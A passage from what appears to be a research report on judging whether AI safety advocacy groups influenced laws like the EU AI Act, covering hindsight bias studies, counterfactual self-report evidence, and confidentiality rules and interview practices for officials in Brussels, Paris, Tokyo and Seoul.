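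Students who did not know the outcome gave the British a 34% chance of winning, while those who had read that the British won gave them 57%. False outcomes had the same effect. Students who had read that the Gurkhas won gave them a 38% chance, compared with 21% among students who did not know the outcome. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events. In all of them, students rated an outcome as more likely if they had read that it happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

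He also expressed the change in odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. On average, learning an outcome roughly doubled its odds. In the earlier example, a group raised a testing duty's chance of passing from 50% to 70%, which meant a 29% chance that the duty, once passed, had needed the group. If hindsight doubles both sets of odds, 70% becomes 82.4% and 50% becomes 66.7%:

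chance that the duty needed the group = (82.4 − 66.7) ÷ 82.4 ≈ 19%

An official with this bias would understate the group's contribution by a third. The calculation assumes that hindsight inflates both chances equally. Fischhoff did not test this, because he never asked his students to imagine the war without one of its causes.

Students' beliefs about the outcome also affected which facts they considered relevant. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale of relevance, students who thought the British had won rated this fact 5.8, against 4.3 among students who had read no ending. An official who knows that the AI Act covers general-purpose AI may likewise remember the French proposal of 2022 as the turning point. If the rules had been dropped, they might have remembered the resistance from Paris and Berlin instead. Hindsight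 could therefore favour an AI safety group, because a memo proposing what later became law looks more important in hindsight than when it arrived.

Asking people to disregard the ending barely helped. In a second experiment, 80 students read an ending and were asked to answer as if they hadn't. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points more likely than students who hadn't known it. In a third experiment, 94 students guessed how likely the outcome had seemed to other students who didn't know the ending. Those who knew the ending overestimated this, guessing 8.7 points higher than those who hadn't read it. An interviewer therefore gains little by saying "try to forget that it passed", or by asking what colleagues expected at the time.

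Fischhoff considered the objection that people may be right to change their estimates. The result of a war is evidence about how strong the armies were, and a comfortable final vote is evidence that a law had more support than anyone realised. An official who concludes from the vote that the duty was safe may have learned something true. But the official may also believe this was obvious in 2022, and so report as a memory something they learned only from the vote.

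### How large is the effect?

Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 people and again found the bias. The average effect was a Cohen's d of 0.60, which is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of answers within them. At that size, the average person who knows an outcome rates it as more likely than about 73% of people who don't know it would. The team also repeated an experiment from Slovic and Fischhoff's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* (1977), in which people judged the results of scientific studies, and found an effect of 0.40 among 608 participants.

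Other replications have been less successful. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, ran the same second experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference between people who knew the outcome and people who didn't. The combined effect across all their comparisons was only 0.12. An online atlas of replications lists one success and two failures for Fischhoff (1975), *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, and both failures come from studies that also examined depressive symptoms.

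*The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), a much older review, falls between these results. It combined 122 studies and found a small average effect, a correlation of 0.17, or a Cohen's d of about 0.35. The size of the effect depended partly on how familiar people were with the task. Hindsight bias is probably real, but the doubling of odds is too uncertain to use as a standard correction. An evaluator who hears "it would have passed anyway" should look for evidence from before the vote rather than simply raising the group's estimated contribution by half, from 19% back to 29%.

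### How experts judge alternative histories

Officials know far more about the AI Act than Fischhoff's students knew about Nepal, but expertise brings a different problem, because experts also have theories about why things happen. Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, studied professional observers of world politics. A "covering law" is a general rule that seems to explain a particular event, such as the rule that nuclear weapons keep great powers from fighting each other. Experts who were strongly committed to such a rule, and who liked explanations to be settled, were more likely to reject suggestions that history had nearly turned out differently.

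Officials in Brussels may judge a group's impact by their general beliefs about how politics works. One official may believe that the EU eventually regulates every important technology, and another that no parliament could have ignored ChatGPT. Either would probably say that the general-purpose AI rules were coming regardless of what any group did. A colleague who thinks that laws depend on who happens to be in the room might give the same group a great deal of credit. These officials could agree on what happened in every meeting and every draft and still disagree about the group's impact, so the evaluator would be measuring their theories of politics. The evaluator can check for this by asking each official about several groups and several clauses. If an official says that nothing would have been different in any of these cases, that answer is little evidence about any one group.

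Tetlock and Lebow also ran experiments in which they encouraged experts to imagine how specific what-if scenarios might have unfolded. Many surprised themselves, which suggests their theories did not completely determine their answers. But the more effort experts put into exploring alternatives, the greater the risk that they would assign too much probability to too many of them.

Suppose an official says there was a 20% chance that the testing duty would have been left out without a certain group. The interviewer then describes four separate ways this could have happened: the Council postpones the subject to another law, Parliament exempts large models, three governments trade the duty away, or the Commission settles for a voluntary promise. The official has learned no new facts, but finds each story plausible and gives each a 15% chance. Since only one could have been the reason, the chances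 add up to 60%, three times the first answer.

A detailed question about the group could have a similar effect. "Would the duty exist if the Future of Life Institute had not published its position paper in August 2021, held a workshop for parliamentary assistants and met negotiators?" gives the official a story in which the group matters, without mentioning the other people who were making the same argument. Tetlock and Lebow did not test questions about lobbying, so the size of this effect is unknown. Still, an evaluator who describes one group's work in detail should describe the rival explanations in as much detail.

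### Comparing self-estimates with a control group

Nobody can check whether an official is right about what would otherwise have happened with a single law. But when participants in a programme estimate how they would have fared without it, researchers can compare their average answer with the results of a control group.

Christoph Mueller, Hansjoerg Gaus and their colleague Rech began testing this in 2014. Participants spent about ten minutes on a website about climate-friendly shopping, reported how they intended to behave, and then estimated what they would have said without seeing the site. *Retrospective Pretest and Counterfactual Self-Report* (Lam and Valencia, 2019) reports that this method's estimate of the website's effect was off by 43%, without giving the direction of the error. Mueller's team had not assigned people to groups at random, so part of that error may reflect differences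 between the groups.

Mueller and Gaus (2018), in *Treatment Effect Estimation Using Self-Estimated Counterfactuals Under Varying Conditions*, ran a better test. They recruited 800 people online for 40 small randomised trials. In each trial, ten people watched a seven-minute video about organ donation and ten did not. Viewers rated either their knowledge of the subject or their attitudes to it, and then estimated what their ratings would have been without the video. Simple averages of the published results for each trial give these figures, on a scale from 0 to 6:

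| | Knowledge | Attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Viewers' rating after the video | 5.00 | 3.69 |
| Viewers' estimate of their rating without it | 3.96 | 3.39 |
| Control group's rating | 3.74 | 3.40 |
| Effect according to viewers | 1.04 | 0.30 |
| Effect according to the control group | 1.26 | 0.29 |

The viewers estimated the video's effect on their attitudes almost exactly, but they underestimated its effect on their knowledge by about 17% because they overestimated how much they would have known without it. This error is consistent with hindsight bias, although it is small enough that it might be due to chance. Mueller and Gaus concluded that the self-estimates were accurate regardless of the participants' level of education or where the question appeared in the survey.

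However, an evaluator of AI policy won't have 400 people's answers to average. In one of the 40 trials, the viewers thought the video had taught them nothing, although they rated their knowledge a full point higher than the control group rated theirs. In another, the viewers thought the video had changed their attitudes by 1.01 points, while the comparison with the control group gave 0.57. Each trial had only ten people in each group, so much of this is noise, but ten is also a realistic number of officials to interview about one law.

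### When the starting point stands in for the counterfactual

Lam and Valencia suspected that people who seem to be estimating what would have happened are really remembering where they started. They surveyed 81 graduate students who had spent an average of two and a half years in their programmes. All rated their current research skills from 1 to 7. A random half then rated their skills on arrival, and the other half rated the skills they would have had if they had never enrolled.

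The two halves gave almost the same answers, 3.17 for skills on arrival and 3.10 for skills without the programme. Yet people usually learn something in two and a half years, at work or at another university, so the second figure should have been higher. The study had no control group to show how much higher, and with 81 people it could have missed a moderate difference. Still, the simplest explanation is that the students asked to estimate their skills without the programme answered the easier question of what their skills were on arrival.

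This would also explain why the videos and websites gave better results. Almost nothing else can change a person's views on organ donation in seven minutes, so the starting point and the counterfactual are nearly the same. They are very different for a law that took almost three years to negotiate. When an official says "without the group there would have been no duty", they may mean only that the draft contained no duty when the group arrived. Dilli Ram Sharma could say roughly the same about pesticides in Nepal, and it is useful evidence. But treating it as the counterfactual credits the group with everything that happened afterwards, including the effect of ChatGPT. This error inflates a group's contribution, while seeing the law as inevitable hides it, and an evaluator can't assume the two cancel out.

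The effect of job training is harder to judge than that of a video, because training lasts longer and many other things affect a person's earnings. *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?* (2020) used data from an American programme that had been evaluated with a randomised experiment. Participants' opinions of whether the training had helped them were unrelated to the statistical estimates of its impact. Their opinions did match things that were easier to see: how much service they had received, how well they were doing afterwards, and how much their situation had improved since before the training.

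Officials have similar clues. They know how often a group visited, whether the law passed and how far the text moved towards what the group wanted. A group that held 20 meetings about a duty that was already certain to pass would seem influential on all three counts. A group that closed a loophole with a single email might seem less influential, because it had little contact with officials and they could overlook such a small change to the text.

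### Judging a decision made by many people

In the organ donation trials, people judged their own thinking. Customers of energy-efficiency programmes face a slightly harder question, which is whether they would have bought an efficient boiler without the subsidy. Programmes ask this to avoid taking credit for purchases that would have happened anyway. Customers may misremember, or say the subsidy was essential in the hope that it will continue, but they are at least describing a single purchase that they controlled.

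An official who says what the AI Act would have contained without AI safety groups has to predict what the Commission, Parliament and 27 governments would have done, and how each would have reacted to the others. In an earlier study by Mueller and Gaus, people watched a documentary about organic food and estimated its effect on them. They estimated the effect on their attitudes more accurately than the effect on their behaviour, and Mueller and Gaus suggested that this was because behaviour has so many causes. This is a reason for caution about officials' estimates, since a law has even more causes and no single official saw all of them.

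Some evidence also concerns people judging a programme's effect on others. Lam and Valencia cite a study of drug education in American high schools, in which staff consistently overestimated how much their programmes had changed the students. The staff had an obvious interest in success, so they were more like an AI safety group assessing its own work than a neutral official. An official who had invited the group in and defended its proposal would be somewhere in between.

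These findings are a reason to ask narrow questions. An evaluator could ask an official, "Would you have put external testing in your draft if you hadn't read that paper?" This concerns one person's decision over a few weeks, which is fairly close to what Mueller and Gaus tested. The evaluator can then ask people in the other institutions what they would have done with a draft that didn't include external testing. They will still be guessing, but about their own part in the decision.

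### What might reduce the errors

Warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, according to *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's look back at the work that followed his experiments. He thinks helping people reconstruct how things looked at the time "might help". Weber, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Hindsight Bias in Forensic Mental Health Novices and Experts*, where they describe debiasing strategies as effective in various areas.

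Asking officials why the outcome could have been different is a sensible way to loosen their certainty, because many of Tetlock and Lebow's experts surprised themselves. Fischhoff's third experiment supports asking specifically for reasons against the outcome, since students who knew the ending gave more reasons for their answers than students in the first experiment who didn't know it. An official may be able to list six causes of the AI Act only because causes are easy to find once a law exists.

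People can also go too far in imagining alternatives, so Tetlock and Lebow recommend balancing the intuitions that come from asking about what happened with those from asking about what didn't. An interviewer could ask how likely the duty was to pass without the group and, later, how likely it was to be left out. If the official says 80% and then 50%, the interviewer could point out that the answers add up to 130% and ask the official to reconsider. If the official can't decide, it is most honest to report a 50% to 80% chance that the duty would have passed anyway.

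Lam and Valencia suggest asking people to compare a programme with another programme rather than with nothing, because they may find this easier. An interviewer could ask an official what the next-best source of the same advice was and how its version differed. *Causal Inference from Hypothetical Evaluations* (Bernheim, Björkegren and colleagues, 2021) statistically combines people's hypothetical answers with data on real choices. Researchers who know how the two are related can learn from hypothetical answers even when those answers are inaccurate. This would be hard to do in AI policy, where there are few comparable decisions to learn from.

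Written forecasts deal with the problem of memory more directly. In early 1972, just before President Nixon travelled to China and the Soviet Union, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people to estimate the chances of various events, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they asked the same people to recall their estimates. People remembered giving higher chances than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower chances to events they believed had not. Officials who describe what they expected in 2022 from the AI Act are trying to remember much further back. A negotiator's email from November 2023 predicting that the duties would be dropped would be better evidence than the same negotiator's memory today.

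In Seoul or Tokyo, an evaluator could ask officials before the next decision to forecast the outcome with and without a group's involvement, as GiveWell's staff partly did for Nepal. These forecasts can still be wrong, since in the Nixon study, events that people had considered extremely unlikely happened too often. If the group does take part, only the forecast that assumed its involvement can be compared with the result. A funder could test forecasts that assume no involvement by collecting them for policies where it turned down a group's application and the group stayed out.

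## How officials in Brussels and Paris talk about outside advice

Officials who remember a decision accurately may still have reasons to describe it differently. They may find it awkward to admit that an outside group shaped a law, or to tell a useful ally that it made no difference. Dür quotes the political scientists Loomis and Cigler on policymakers' "claims of freedom from any outside influence", but their survey covered research on the United States. It is a reason to watch for such denials in Brussels and Paris, though it does not show how common they are there.

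### Reasons to deny influence

EU civil servants have a legal reason to be careful about crediting outside groups. *Regulation No 31 (EEC), 11 (EAEC)* (1962), which contains the Staff Regulations, requires them to act solely in the Union's interests and to "neither seek nor take instructions" from any organisation outside their institution. An official who reads a group's paper and agrees with it is not taking instructions, but may worry that "we used their wording" sounds too much like it, especially if the group will publish the remark.

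Officials may also feel that the text is theirs. Laurens (2007), in *« “Pourquoi” et “comment” poser les questions qui fâchent ? »*, describes about sixty interviews with French senior officials and politicians, mostly about immigration policy in the 1960s and 1970s. When Laurens asked about their daily work, they tended to move quickly to the broad policies they believed they had started. Someone who has defended a paragraph through months of meetings may sincerely feel that they wrote it, even if somebody else emailed them the first version.

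Two other motives are plausible, but there is less direct evidence for them. Officials may fear appearing to be controlled by a lobby, particularly when campaigners count and publish meetings with lobbyists. They may also want to protect a minister or commissioner out of loyalty, because saying that a group supplied an idea implies that the politician who took credit for it did not come up with it.

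Some denials are sincere but mistaken. Dür gives the example of EU farm policy, where the Commission probably anticipates how farm lobbies will react before it proposes a reform. An official could truthfully say that no lobbyist asked for a change, even though the draft would have been bolder without the lobbies.

### Reasons to give too much credit

The EU treaties require the Commission to consult widely, so an official who says no submission changed anything comes close to admitting that the consultation was a formality. Naming a non-profit whose advice improved the text makes the process look better. An official may also want a friendly group to keep its funding, because it will defend the law when others try to weaken it.

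Dür notes that people who rate rival groups may exaggerate those groups' influence to provoke a backlash against them, and an official who dislikes the AI Act could exaggerate the influence of AI safety groups for the same reason. Officials may also misremember unconnected events as cause and effect. If a group held a workshop in April and an amendment appeared in May, an official may later recall the workshop as the cause.

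The Commission officials in the structured interviews described earlier rated only 8% of the groups they named as not decisive, so they did not routinely deny influence. Officials' bias probably depends on who is asking. They may be inclined to deny influence when a reporter asks whether lobbyists wrote the law, and to exaggerate it when a funder asks whether its grant was worthwhile. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that officials in either city lean one way and correct every answer by the same amount.

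### Many authors in Brussels

In the Commission, one unit usually writes the first draft of a law, other departments comment on it, and the commissioners adopt it together. In Parliament, the members responsible for the bill negotiate amendments with other political groups, and their assistants do much of the drafting. In the Council, the member state holding the presidency circulates compromise texts, and delegations from the 27 governments respond. Negotiators from the three institutions then agree on the final wording.

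Suppose an AI safety group persuades an official at a ministry in The Hague to propose a sentence about external testing. The Dutch delegation sends it to the chair, the chair adds it to a compromise text, and Parliament accepts it in the final negotiations. A parliamentary assistant would say the sentence came from the Council, and the chair's staff would say it came from the Dutch. Both would be right, and both could say in good faith that no AI safety group was involved. Only the official in The Hague knows about the group, and an evaluator in Brussels may never meet that official.

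Officials can also underestimate a group that worked on every institution. Suppose a duty has to survive three stages, with an 80% chance at each stage without the group and a 90% chance with it. Each official would honestly report a small difference of 10 percentage points. Over the whole process, however, the chances are:

without the group = 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 51%

with the group = 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 73%

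The group added about 22 points, more than twice the increase any one official saw. The calculation assumes that the result at one stage does not affect the chances at the next. This is a simplification, because a duty with strong support in the Council would probably do better in the final negotiations too.

The choice of interviewees matters a great deal. Dür warns that Commission officials in Brussels are usually the easiest to reach and may have a stake in a particular version of events.

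### What EU staff may disclose

Article 17 of the EU Staff Regulations forbids officials to disclose, without authorisation, information they received in the line of duty, unless it is already public or accessible to the public. The duty continues after they leave. According to DALDEWOLF's *The Offici@l 87* (2023), a law firm's newsletter for EU staff, the article exists to preserve trust between the institutions and their employees, and the courts have applied it even to someone serving out a notice period at home. European Parliament staff acknowledge the same duty by signing its *Declaration of Confidentiality* (2019).

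This rule restricts the most useful questions more than the least useful ones. An official may be unable to answer "What was in the draft before you read the group's paper?" because that draft may never have become public, but can give an opinion on whether the group was helpful without revealing anything confidential. A cautious official may therefore praise the group while withholding the facts an evaluator would need to check that praise. Starting from drafts that are already public would help, because Article 17 does not cover them. The official could then explain a visible change, although the reasons for it might still be confidential.

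Under Article 17a, officials have a right to freedom of expression, but they must tell their institution before they publish anything about the Union's work or have someone else publish it. To object, the institution must show within 30 working days that publication could seriously harm the Union's legitimate interests. If it does not reply in time, the official can assume it has no objection. DALDEWOLF's *The Offici@l legal newsletter n.105* (2025) observes that social media have made it harder to balance this freedom against officials' duties to their employer.

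Institutions sometimes object to officials publishing. In the General Court of the EU's *Case T-585/16* (2017), an official challenged the EU's diplomatic service over its refusal to let her publish an article. A confidential research interview is different from an article, but a named quotation in a public evaluation might count as causing something to be published, which gives officials a reason to insist on anonymity.

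These rules do not bind everyone who worked on the AI Act. Members of Parliament are elected politicians, not officials. National negotiators in the Council work for their own governments, so a French negotiator in Brussels has to follow French rules.

### Discretion and reserve in Paris

French civil servants have a duty of professional discretion, which covers facts they learn through their work. CDG33 (2024), a body that supports local government employers around Bordeaux, explains that they must not reveal such facts even to colleagues who don't need to know them. Regulations create some exceptions, such as for public access to documents. Otherwise, according to an online law course by UNJF, civil servants can be released from this duty only by an express decision of the authority they work for. The course cites a 2003 ruling by the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court.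 A manager's informal permission to talk may therefore not be enough.

The duty of reserve, or *devoir de réserve*, requires public employees to show restraint in how they express their views, especially political ones. Those who ignore it risk disciplinary action. In a written answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, the government explained that judges had created this duty and that the general civil service laws did not state it explicitly. In *Obligations déontologiques*, a summary for its staff, La Rochelle Université tells employees not to make remarks that could damage the neutrality or reputation of the public service.

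French guides disagree about when the duty of reserve applies. The *Guide du devoir de réserve et de la liberté d'expression*, written by Nos services publics, a collective of public servants, limits it to what people say outside their jobs. CDG33 applies it both at work and in private life. The disagreement probably makes little difference to an evaluator, because the *Guide* says that neutrality governs what officials say at work, so either way an official should be cautious about telling an interviewer that the minister gave in to a company.

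In a counterfactual interview, asking what an earlier draft contained involves the duty of discretion, and asking whether the minister would have acted without a group can involve the duty of reserve. Neither duty forbids officials to speak to researchers, and many do, as the fieldwork described below shows. But an evaluator should not treat a refusal as a sign that the official is hiding an embarrassing connection.

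### Signed letters about a group's impact

A group might ask an official to sign a short statement about its contribution, which it could show to funders. Neither Brussels nor Paris appears to have a specific rule on such statements, so the general duties apply.

In Brussels, the official could not reveal confidential information in the letter without permission, and would probably have to notify the institution if the group planned to publish the letter. The official would also have to consider whether endorsing one lobby group would conflict with the duty of impartiality. In Paris, the official would need explicit permission to include any internal facts, and publicly praising a group that campaigns on a contested law might breach the duty of reserve. In both cities, the safest course would be to get written permission from the official's employer.

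Even when an official has permission to sign a letter, it is weaker evidence than an interview. Courtesy bias is likely because the official knows the group will read the letter, and nobody can ask follow-up questions. Groups also have no reason to collect letters saying that they changed nothing. An evaluator who receives five favourable letters does not know how many officials declined to write one, or whether they declined because of the group's work or because of the rules.

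### Ministers' private offices

French ministers have private offices of personal advisers, called *cabinets*. Siwek-Pouydesseau (1974), in *La politisation des hauts fonctionnaires en France*, describes these offices as political bodies staffed mostly by civil servants. An adviser may therefore have a career official's training and habits while working on a minister's political priorities.

An evaluator who relies on a ministry's organisation chart could miss these advisers. Bachir and Bussat (2000), in *L'entretien en actes*, discuss research on who shaped French health and family policy between 1981 and 1997. The researchers began with directories and published biographies, but these did not identify everyone who mattered, so they asked people involved in particular measures who else to see. This led them to advisers with more or less official roles in ministers' private offices, to the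 finance ministry, to the national audit court and to informal meeting places.

One of Laurens's interviews shows how much a private office can matter to a civil servant. In 1966 Michel Massenet, who ran social programmes for Algerian migrants, was trying to influence which ministry his post would join. Almost forty years later, Laurens showed him a note Massenet had written at the time. Massenet explained that he had wanted more power and had preferred the social affairs ministry because the minister was his former professor. He had expected no private office to come between them.

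Most officials do not have such direct access. A civil servant may send a draft to the private office and get it back with a new paragraph but no explanation. If an AI safety group had met the minister's adviser, the civil servant could sincerely deny that the group had any influence. When France proposed rules for general-purpose AI in 2022, and again when it resisted strict ones in 2023, advisers may have known reasons for these positions that the drafters did not.

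### Interviewing people who are used to being in charge

French researchers have argued for decades about how to interview powerful people. Laurens recounts a dispute between two well-known works. In 1994, Hélène Chamboredon and colleagues described how, as novice sociologists, they had felt intimidated by grand offices and by interviewees who made them feel out of their depth. In a 1999 collection on interviewing leaders, the political scientist Samy Cohen wrote that this emphasis on social dominance exaggerated the interviewee's power and gave researchers an excuse for poor preparation. He had never found senior officials to be a united group that refused to answer questions.

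Laurens thinks the two sides asked different things. Cohen mainly wanted to know how institutions worked and who made decisions, while Chamboredon's team also wanted to understand interviewees' backgrounds and social position, which the interviewees found more intrusive. Laurens favours the second approach and so is not neutral, but the distinction is useful. Who proposed an amendment is the kind of question Cohen's interviewees answered readily, but asking officials whether their own draft would have been worse without outside help comes closer to challenging their competence.

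Cohen's collection also includes a chapter by Christian Lequesne on interviewing the politicians and officials involved in European integration. According to Laurens, Lequesne found that interviewees could enjoy answering questions about subjects that mattered to them. This suggests that officials in Brussels may be more willing to talk to a well-informed evaluator than the confidentiality rules imply. But people who enjoy a conversation can still give inaccurate answers, and researchers may also choose whom they meet. Another contributor, Pierre Muller, acknowledged that he had never interviewed a senior official he disliked.

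#### Old notes and new memories

Laurens often brought archival documents to interviews. One former administrator said his department had not considered the economic effects of migration on the labour market since the early 1970s. When Laurens mentioned a 1972 conference in Bonn, the man said the trip had been "tourism" and he had completely forgotten the meeting. Laurens then handed him the man's own notes, which raised the question of whether immigrants made French workers more likely to abandon certain jobs. As he read, the man conceded part of the point, adding that the national employers' federation had held a similar position and that the subject had been something of a minefield.

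The administrator did not mention the employers until he saw his notes, and even then he did not say they had influenced him. An evaluator could get a similar result by showing an official an early draft and asking where a sentence came from. But the evaluator should not automatically trust the document over the official's memory. The administrator still maintained that the conference had mainly been about migrants' legal status, and he may have been right, since a note records what an official wrote for an institution, not everything officials thought.

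Laurens had access to ministry archives because the events were about thirty years old. An evaluator of the AI Act will have fewer internal notes, but officials' memories will be fresher.

#### Permission, anonymity and confidences

Institutions can help researchers gain access as well as block it. Bachir and Bussat report that members of France's national ethics committee wanted their president's permission before agreeing to be interviewed. The National AIDS Council first asked the researchers to present their project to a full meeting. Its members were then very cooperative, and provided unpublished minutes and letters exchanged with politicians. A similar approach to a ministry might produce documents that no individual official could hand over, but it could also let colleagues agree on a common story before the interviews.

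Interviewees often asked Bachir and Bussat whom else they had met and what those people had said. The two researchers recommend answering such questions within the limits of discretion, since some openness builds trust. Those limits should be strict in a counterfactual interview, because if an evaluator reveals that a colleague has credited a certain group, the next official's agreement is much weaker evidence.

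Promising anonymity is standard practice, but Laurens points out that removing a person's name can also remove information about their position, which readers need to interpret what they said. The problem is worse when few people worked on a decision. Colleagues may easily identify "a French official who worked on the 2022 proposal," while "an EU policymaker" gives the reader almost no information about what the person could have seen.

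Off-the-record remarks are not necessarily more reliable than public ones. Bachir and Bussat interviewed the head of a French family association who had held several posts in policy bodies. He avoided questions about his part in particular measures but talked at length about lunches and private meetings with politicians, some of which, he said, the press had never discovered. Most of this turned out to be exaggerated or impossible to verify, and it revealed little about how anyone had made a decision. An official who says privately that a group "practically wrote" a clause may be telling the same kind of story.

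Laurens sometimes quoted remarks that interviewees had hinted they would rather keep private. A member of the Conseil d'État told him that he need not put everything in his thesis, then explained that he had got a senior post with help from an influential acquaintance at the president's office. Laurens published the exchange without the names, arguing that respect for such hints should not always come before research. An evaluator of an AI safety group would be unwise to do the same, because the officials are few, they talk to one another, and the group may need their trust again. Laurens himself accepts that researchers should not make later fieldwork impossible for others.

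#### Recording and retirement

Laurens considered it a failure when he could not record an interview, because notes replace the interviewee's words with the researcher's. Cohen never used a recorder and relied on detailed notes. Laurens's argument is strong for a counterfactual interview, where the difference between "it would have failed" and "it might have failed" can change the conclusion. But some officials will speak only if nobody records them. Bachir and Bussat mention that researchers sometimes let interviewees review the transcript. This could reassure an official, but it also lets them tone down their most revealing answer. The evaluator should therefore keep track of the changes.

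Laurens's interviews lasted from about 50 minutes to more than four hours. A third of the interviewees had retired, which he thinks partly explains why they spoke so freely. Retired officials may worry less about a minister's reaction, but more time has passed since the events they describe, and former EU officials are still bound by confidentiality.

Gaining an interviewee's trust also takes time, and it does not guarantee a true account. One of Bachir and Bussat's interviewees had worked for the Vichy government during the German occupation, but he did not describe that period until the researchers had met him three times. He then recalled Vichy as a spa town where people in his position did not know about the arrests.

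### What a comparison of the two cities would need

No published study appears to compare how officials in Brussels and Paris credit outside advice, so it would be a guess to say that French officials are secretive by nature or that Brussels officials are more open because they are used to lobbyists. The written rules in both places have a similar main effect, which is to protect confidential information and restrain public comment. Most of the detailed fieldwork described here took place in France and concerned immigration, health or family policy, so it may not predict how officials will talk about AI.

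Nationality and workplace are also hard to separate. The Commission employs French people, and French negotiators work in Brussels on instructions from Paris. If a Commission drafter credited a group with changing policy and a French minister's adviser did not, the difference could come from their jobs, their employers or what each of them saw.

Bachir and Bussat describe a similar difficulty in their research on family associations in France and England. The people they interviewed in the two countries did not hold equivalent positions, and questions about an association's origins, which were essential in France, revealed little in England. Asking French and German negotiators about the same clause of the AI Act would be a fairer test of national differences, since they did the same job in the same Council meetings.

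## How officials in Tokyo and Seoul talk about outside advice

The term "courtesy bias" goes back to Emily Jones's 1963 article *The Courtesy Bias in South-East Asian Surveys*. It covers surveys of the public, in which people may treat an unfamiliar interviewer as a guest. The article is weak evidence about ministry officials in Tokyo or Seoul, because neither city is in South-East Asia and officials are used to saying little and can refuse to answer. They also may not know which answer would please a researcher who hasn't named the group being evaluated.

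Good manners could also bias officials' answers either way. A modest official might play down the ministry's part in a law, leaving more credit for outsiders, while a loyal one might give the ministry all the credit.

### Answering styles in Japan and Korea

*Response Style and Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Rating Scales* (Chen, Lee and Stevenson, 1995) compared 944 Japanese and 2,174 American high school students, along with students in Taiwan and Canada. The students answered 57 questions about school and daily life on scales from 1 to 7. The Japanese students chose the midpoint 17.0 times on average and the Americans 11.7 times, a large difference (Cohen's d of about 0.86, calculated from the published means and standard deviations). The Americans chose the two ends of the scale 15.0 times and the Japanese 13.0 times, a much smaller difference (d of about 0.23).

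The researchers nevertheless call these differences small, because they hardly affected comparisons between countries. When they merged the seven points into three, so that avoiding the extremes no longer mattered, the number of questions on which Japanese and American students differed significantly fell from 47 to 46.

An evaluator who wants to compare ratings from Tokyo and Brussels can make a rough estimate of the distortion. Suppose that Europeans answer like the Americans in this study, and that each extra midpoint answer from Tokyo replaces a 6. The average rating in Tokyo would then fall by:

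5.3 extra midpoints ÷ 57 questions × (6 − 4) ≈ 0.19

Answering style alone could therefore explain a gap of 0.2 points between the two cities, but probably not a gap of a full point.

Tasaki and Shin (2017), in *日本人の回答バイアス* ("Response bias among Japanese people"), found that Japanese and Korean participants were less inclined than Americans to agree with whatever a question stated. This does not support the idea that East Asians say yes to be polite. The Japanese and Korean participants chose midpoints more often than the Americans, but the three nationalities did not differ significantly in their use of extreme answers. A preliminary analysis by van de Vijver and van Hemert suggests that the tendency to agree has a small but systematic effect on survey answers across countries.

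These comparisons of Japan, Korea and the United States come from students, not elites. An official who spent a year on one clause knows far more about it than a teenager knows about their own sporting ability, and knowledge can change how people use a scale. *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* (Harzing, 2017) reports that people who had studied differences between countries gave more extreme answers to questions about behaviour, probably because they were more confident. A drafter in Seoul might therefore use the ends of the scale more readily than a student there.

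It is also unclear how much of the difference comes from culture. Chen and colleagues expected people who value standing out from the group to use the midpoint less. Among Japanese students, the correlation between individualism and midpoint use was −0.24, so individualism accounted for about 6% of the variation. East Asian students also differed among themselves. Asked whether they stick to their beliefs when people around them disagree, Japanese students averaged 4.8, Taiwanese students 4.0 and Americans 5.7, so Japan was almost as far from Taiwan as from the United States.

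Some Japanese psychologists reject the common view that Japanese people are more collectivist than Americans. In 1999 Yohtaro Takano and Eiko Osaka reviewed 15 studies comparing the two groups and concluded that almost none supported it. An evaluator who explains away an official's answer as "Japanese politeness" relies on a generalisation that researchers still dispute even for ordinary people.

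### Official lines and private views in Tokyo

Guides to Japan often distinguish *tatemae*, the position a person states because it suits their role, from *honne*, what the person privately thinks. An official asked about an AI safety group might say, as *tatemae*, that the ministry considered a wide range of opinions. The official's *honne* might be that the group's memo made a weak draft usable, or that nobody read the memo.

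*Japan Studies at a Distance* (Hartley 2017) describes interviews with Japanese officials and business executives in South-East Asia. Japan's development agency, JICA, had published a strategy for Thailand in language so bland that it seemed to commit the agency to very little, but a JICA employee in Bangkok explained the fairly concrete aims behind each phrase. Several interviewees also told Hartley that when Japan's prime minister praised "high quality infrastructure", he was implicitly criticising cheaper Chinese projects.

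Both examples fit *tatemae*, but Hartley attributes JICA's vagueness to diplomacy, since other countries might have objected if the agency had stated its aims openly. A French or German aid agency would have the same reason to be vague. Evaluators should ask officials what a public document meant, because what a ministry accepted from outsiders may not be clear from the wording alone.

Hartley also noticed two habits that matter for counterfactual questions. Interviewees tended to go along with a leading question rather than correct it, so asking "Was the group's advice important?" could produce many meaningless yeses. He recommends asking open questions or offering a choice between alternatives. Some interviewees also avoided giving their own views by citing a news story or a statement from Tokyo. Junior and middle-ranking staff did this most often, while older people in fairly senior posts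 worried less about the institutional line, which suggests that rank and job security explain at least part of the caution.

These are one researcher's impressions, and he did not ask a matched group of Europeans the same questions. Americans can be obliging too, as legislators and lobbyists showed when they rated a placebo organisation.

Hartley found Japanese professionals abroad "surprisingly open", much more so than others from Northeast Asia, and some one-hour appointments lasted two or three hours. His experience also contradicts the stereotype of the closed Japanese official. However, he believes that Japanese people who work abroad are more self-critical than those at home, so his success in Bangkok may not carry over to a ministry in Tokyo.

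Researchers have gained good access inside Japan, but it can take a long time. *Doing Fieldwork in Japan*, a 2003 collection edited by Theodore Bestor and colleagues, includes chapters by the legal scholar David Johnson, who made more than 200 extended visits to the prosecutors' office in Kobe, and Ellis Krauss, who spent years on and off in television newsrooms. An evaluator with an hour for each official should not expect the candour that Johnson could earn over so many visits.

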